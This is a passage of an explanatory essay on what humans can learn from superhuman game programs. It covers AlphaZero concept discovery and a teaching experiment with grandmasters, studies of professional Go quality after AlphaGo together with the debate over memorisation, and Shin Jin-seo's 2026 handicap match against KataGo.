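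Such explanations still cover only a small part of what a network does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) concludes that most current research addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. The Leela Zero study explains most of one judgement about ladders in one direction, but much less of how the network forms it. Lin and colleagues explain individual positions in detail, but those explanations do not show what share of the network's playing strength comes from features they can name.

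Their checks also show that a sensible name can describe a feature incompletely. For each of about 20 features, they wrote an exact rule and measured its precision, the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and its recall, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature was active. A feature for "opponent's knight" scored 100% on both. One for "the opponent's queen threatens checkmate" had a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%, so it was inactive in nine out of ten cases where its name applied.

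Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several features divide up what people treat as one category. If so, the network distinguishes kinds of checkmate threat that the rule treats as the same. Players might recognise the distinction if they compared the threats that activate the feature with those that do not, or chess might have no word for it.

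## Teaching a network's patterns to human players

Go players learn good shape mostly from examples, and they may be able to learn a network's patterns the same way, even if nobody can describe them. The most direct test used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and five colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that experts lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), contains more of the players' comments. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human concepts in AlphaZero, so the new search needed a way to exclude those.

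### Finding a candidate concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps another player or program with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They looked for concepts that guide a plan over several moves and represented each one as a vector in the activation space of one layer.

To find suitable positions, the researchers used two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and kept only those where the two versions' policy networks preferred different moves. This made basic concepts less likely to turn up, since both versions should have learned them.

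In each position, the tree search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers, along with other lines that it explored and rejected. The researchers recorded the network's activations at every step of these lines and looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, which is T moves long, and z⁻(t, j) stands for the activations after t moves of a rejected line that branches off at move j. The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe, and gives the concept's score in that position.

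The inequality requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. This assumes that AlphaZero prefers the line because it increases something, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. If a concept mattered only to the player carrying out the plan, they compared every second position. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the search might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

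Using a range of values for j adds rejected lines that branch off at different points. Many vectors can separate a single pair of lines, and each extra line rules some of them out. The last branch comes five moves before the end, which leaves enough moves to compare the lines.

The quantity to minimise, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it pushes most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Suppose a layer has only two activations, (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 1) give scores of 4 and 3, a gap of 1. The weights (0.5, 0) give scores of 1.5 and 0.5, also a gap of 1, but their absolute values sum to 0.5 instead of 2. The second vector is better, and it uses only one activation. A vector of zeros also satisfies the formula as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring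 a minimum gap.

Finding such a vector is not yet evidence of a concept. One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, while eight positions, each compared with three rejected lines, give at most 24 conditions. With so many weights to adjust, some vector will nearly always satisfy the conditions, even if it reflects only a chance feature of one position.

Schut and colleagues checked the method on known concepts. In the layer with 16,384 activations, the inequality held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a type of piece, 92% when it was a theme from a collection of strategic puzzles, and 76% when it came from the chess engine Stockfish. For a random vector, it should hold for about half. Shifting AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a puzzle theme also made its policy network solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network's choice of move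 depended on at least some of these directions.

### Filtering the candidates

The researchers then tested whether another program could learn the concept from examples. For each vector, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same inequalities. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

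The student trained on some of the prototypes by reducing the difference between its own move probabilities, q, and AlphaZero's, p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p / q)

This is the cross-entropy from AlphaGo Zero's training loss minus its lowest possible value, so it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers then measured how often the student chose AlphaZero's move in prototypes it had not trained on.

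In the published examples, students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. But it also became better at random positions than the students trained on them, so it evidently learned some chess beyond the one concept from the prototypes.

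This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter checked whether a concept was new to people, using 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's. The researchers ran the network on both sets and found the main directions in which the activations varied, called u for the human games and w for AlphaZero's. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from k directions of each kind:

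novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢwᵢ‖²

The researchers chose the coefficients β and γ to minimise the error of each reconstruction. If the error is 0.30 with the directions from human games and 0.22 with those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.08. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

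The novelty score depends on what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. Schut and colleagues point out that human players often choose a simple way to win because they have limited time and energy. AlphaZero's training doesn't reward winning quickly, so it may take a slow route. A grandmaster might understand the slow plan and still avoid it, and the filter would count the plan as new.

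### Testing four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had also worked on the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero, so he already knew the program's style. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

In the first phase, the players looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and part of its search. The third phase used new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names:

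| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

On one concept, a player went from no correct answers to two out of four. In an early puzzle for this concept, the player put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. White lost no time because Black had also used a move, and the pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king.

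After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the player called the move "clever" and explained how White could use the pawn as a target. Schut and colleagues consider a later queen sacrifice more novel. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved, but the player's published comment doesn't mention the sacrifice. In another puzzle on the same concept, the player described AlphaZero's plan to advance a pawn from in front of its own king as "not natural".

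The two puzzles this player later solved involved moves that improved one side's pieces while restricting the opponent's. Grandmasters use both ideas all the time. Schut and colleagues say that the separate elements are familiar and that AlphaZero combines them in a new way. This fits the convergence view, according to which most unnamed features should refine familiar concepts.

Another concept involved giving up material in return for space. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle and was convinced by its further analysis. In a later puzzle, the same player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance, which applied the same idea, but rejected it because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed there.

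The scores may understate how much the players learned, because in the last phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues attribute this to players overthinking or being drawn to more familiar strategies.

### A new concept or a taste for odd moves

Across 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The gain is right, but the standard error does not fit the results. Because scores change by whole puzzles, eight increases and two decreases give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. That puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure.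 Luck still does not explain the overall improvement very well, though it could easily account for a single player's gain of one or two puzzles.

It is harder to say what the players learned, because they could have improved just by learning to distrust the natural move. By the last phase, each had seen at least a dozen puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, many of which differed from the natural move. Suppose a player narrows every puzzle down to three moves, and the natural one is correct in 10% of the puzzles and each of the others in 45%. A player who always chooses the natural move scores 10%, while one who picks at random between the other two scores 45%.

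Schut and colleagues recognise that the study may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They argue that top grandmasters search for such moves anyway and so should be less susceptible than weaker players. This is reasonable, but the players found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the first puzzles, so they could still have become much more adventurous.

A control group would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers had already used one for the networks, training some student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In a comparable experiment with people, some players would see solutions from the concepts in the final test, and others would see equally surprising solutions from unrelated concepts. If both groups improved by the same amount, they would probably have learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. Distinguishing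 a final score of 47% from one of 35% by two standard errors would take about 130 puzzles in each group. That is a lot for four world-class players, but strong players below the top level could also take part.

The experiment also cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, which ruled out most of their candidates. They call the result a proof of concept and say that a larger study is needed.

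### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, the evidence comes from professionals who have been able to study with superhuman programs since about 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had suggested that players learned most from programs in that part of the game.

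They measured a move's quality by comparing it with KataGo's choice in the same position:

quality = 100 − (KataGo's win rate − the player's win rate)

If KataGo estimates a win rate of 55% for its preferred move and 52% for the professional's, the quality of the professional's move is 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence that did not appear in any earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scores 50.

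Quality changed fairly little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Games also began to depart from earlier ones sooner. A regression that allowed for differences between players and between move numbers estimated how the quality of new and other moves had changed. The following figures are percentage points of win rate, measured from the level of other moves before the arrival of strong programs:

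| Type of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The first new move in a game improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as the other moves. It used to be considerably worse than an ordinary move and is now only slightly worse, which supports the idea that players have become better at innovating. But each game has only one first new move, so these moves account for only about 3% of the total gain over the first 60 moves. New moves could also have led to positions that players then handled better, but the regression does not measure that effect.

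Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found that professional play improved, using 749,190 moves from around the time a strong Go program became publicly available. The improvement was largest early in the game, and players agreed with the program's suggestions more often.

### Could the players have memorised it?

Professionals could produce this improvement by memorising KataGo's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the quality of the other moves also rose. Quality rose too for moves played immediately after the opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, when a player might have run out of memorised moves.

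Their other main argument is that play also improved later in the opening, when players could not have memorised the best move for the whole board. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was not in the database, yet quality improved up to move 50. To check whether players were copying new moves they had first seen on a computer, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records, and the increase in novelty hardly changed.

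A competitive Go player disputes these tests in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. Go players memorise joseki in separate corners, which have little effect on one another early on, rather than whole boards. The critic cites a practice game that departed from a database of 80,000 games at move 7. Up to move 36, both players still played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

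Two corner sequences can each be familiar even if nobody has ever played them in the same game. If players know 50 common sequences that can be played in any of the four corners, those sequences can combine in 50⁴ = 6.25 million ways. Most of the resulting boards would be new to the database, but players would need to remember only 50 sequences.

The critic also points out that ten or more moves may be about equally good in the opening, and that professionals know many of KataGo's alternatives to its first choice. Removing the first choice therefore leaves many memorised moves in the data. When an opponent plays KataGo's second choice, the position may still be familiar to both players.

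This criticism seriously weakens the argument that players did more than memorise, but it does not show that they only memorised, because the same improvement would appear if they had learned why the new joseki work. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by finding moves that are new within one corner and checking how well the opponent responds. Players who understand the joseki should find a good answer more often than players did before 2016, while those who know only the sequence should do no better.

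### The game after move 60

The critic's larger claim is that professionals have not improved in the moves after the opening, which matter most. A typical game lasts about 240 moves, and the first 60 rarely decide it. In the critic's own games, those 60 moves contain no more than five to ten real decisions. The critic says that an earlier paper by some of the same researchers found no improvement after move 60. Vazquez Nuñez (2026), a Go teacher who appears to be the same critic, repeats the argument in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* and sees no evidence that players maintain a higher level after the opening.

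The size of the opening gain is easier to judge in points on the board. An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points over a player's first 30 moves. The critic reports that one extra point for White on an empty board raises its win rate from 44% to 60%, as calculated on a home computer. On that scale, the improvement is worth a little more than one point per player. The conversion is rough, because a point has less effect on the win rate when one side is far ahead. A gain of one point matters to professionals but does not transform their playing strength.

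Win rates also make the later game hard to assess. A player with a 10% chance of winning cannot lose 15 percentage points on a move, however bad it is. In a close game, a one-point mistake might lower the player's chance of winning by that much. If both players now handle the opening better, more games may still be close at move 60, and later mistakes will then lower win rates more than equally large mistakes did in the past. Professionals could therefore have improved after move 60 without their measured quality going up.

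KataGo also predicts the score, so researchers could repeat the analysis in points. They would need to compare positions that were about equally close and complicated. If players still lost as many points per move after move 60 as they did before 2016, the critic's interpretation would be much stronger.

Players' improvement in the opening may still come partly from understanding, not just copying. The later game requires more exact calculation, and understanding corner sequences better may not help much with that. For example, players can understand why the early 3-3 invasion works without getting better at calculating a fight at move 150.

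### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo to mark ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game on 17 July, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July, and won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July.

KataGo started the second game with a long, complicated joseki, one of those players have learned from programs since AlphaGo. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board. He had probably memorised much of the sequence, since he had spent months studying KataGo. Settling so much of the board helped him because it left KataGo fewer chances to catch up.

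Shin could not have prepared the rest of the game in the same way. Before the match, he had said he would avoid fighting as much as possible, but at move 102 he cut a large white group in the centre in two. KataGo estimated a lower chance of winning for this move than for a quieter one. He said afterwards that he made the cut only because he had enough time left to fight. He won the fight, which secured his lead.

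In the third game Shin concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. He began that game about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo still gained about seven points. In the second game it gained about 13 or 14. A player with a large lead often gives up points for safety, so these figures do not measure the difference in strength exactly, but they are no evidence that he would have won without the handicap.

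Shin said that he still could not be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones, according to The Korea Times. He is right to be cautious after three games, because a player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin also thought that KataGo had a weakness when behind, since it did not take desperate risks. A human opponent giving a handicap would normally try to complicate the game, so his success may partly reflect how KataGo plays from a losing position.

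Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, believed that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from programs. Before the match, some analysts had suggested that a human might need six. Park may be right, but the match cannot confirm it, because no top player from before 2016 played KataGo under the same conditions. Strong players who have studied little with programs could test his claim by playing KataGo at two and three stones, although they would probably differ from Shin in other ways too.

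### Memorising a move and understanding it

A player can memorise a machine's move by learning which position it goes with. To understand the move, the player also has to know which changes in the position would make it wrong, and what to play instead. This matters in a sequence like the one in Shin's second game, where the opponent makes about 25 of the 50 moves. If the opponent has two reasonable choices on just ten of those turns, the sequence has at least 1,024 versions. A player can memorise some of them but needs to understand the reason for each move to handle the rest.

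A good move often looks obvious once a program has shown it, so players can easily mistake recognising the move for being able to find it themselves. Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half the students at an online Go school used a program during at least one game. Many believed that they were still making their own decisions and improving. The essay suggests that such players rarely discover how little they could do without the program. It relies on one teacher's experience, mostly of people who cheated, so it may not apply to professionals who study their games afterwards.

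A reader's comment on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* compares this to mathematics, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the chess experiment, for example, the grandmaster who found AlphaZero's analysis convincing later rejected a move based on the same concept. Asking players whether a machine's move makes sense is therefore a poor way to test whether they have learned the concept behind it.

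Another reader points out that Go players have always copied the openings of successful masters, even before computers, mostly without understanding them at first. Understanding may come later, after players have tried a move in enough games and seen how opponents respond. If so, the improvement in professional openings could have begun as memorisation and later come to reflect understanding, and an average over several years would not distinguish the two stages.

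Pairs of similar positions would provide a better test. Many joseki depend on whether a ladder works, so researchers could take a sequence that players have learned from KataGo and add a distant stone that breaks the ladder. The corner would look the same, but the best move would change. Players who had only memorised the sequence would play it in both positions, while those who understood it would choose a different move when the ladder was broken.

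The same approach would work with the grandmasters. Researchers could mix puzzles that require one of AlphaZero's concepts with similar positions in which the natural move is best. Players who had learned when the concept applies would do well on both, while those who had merely come to favour strange moves would improve on the puzzles but do worse on the other positions.
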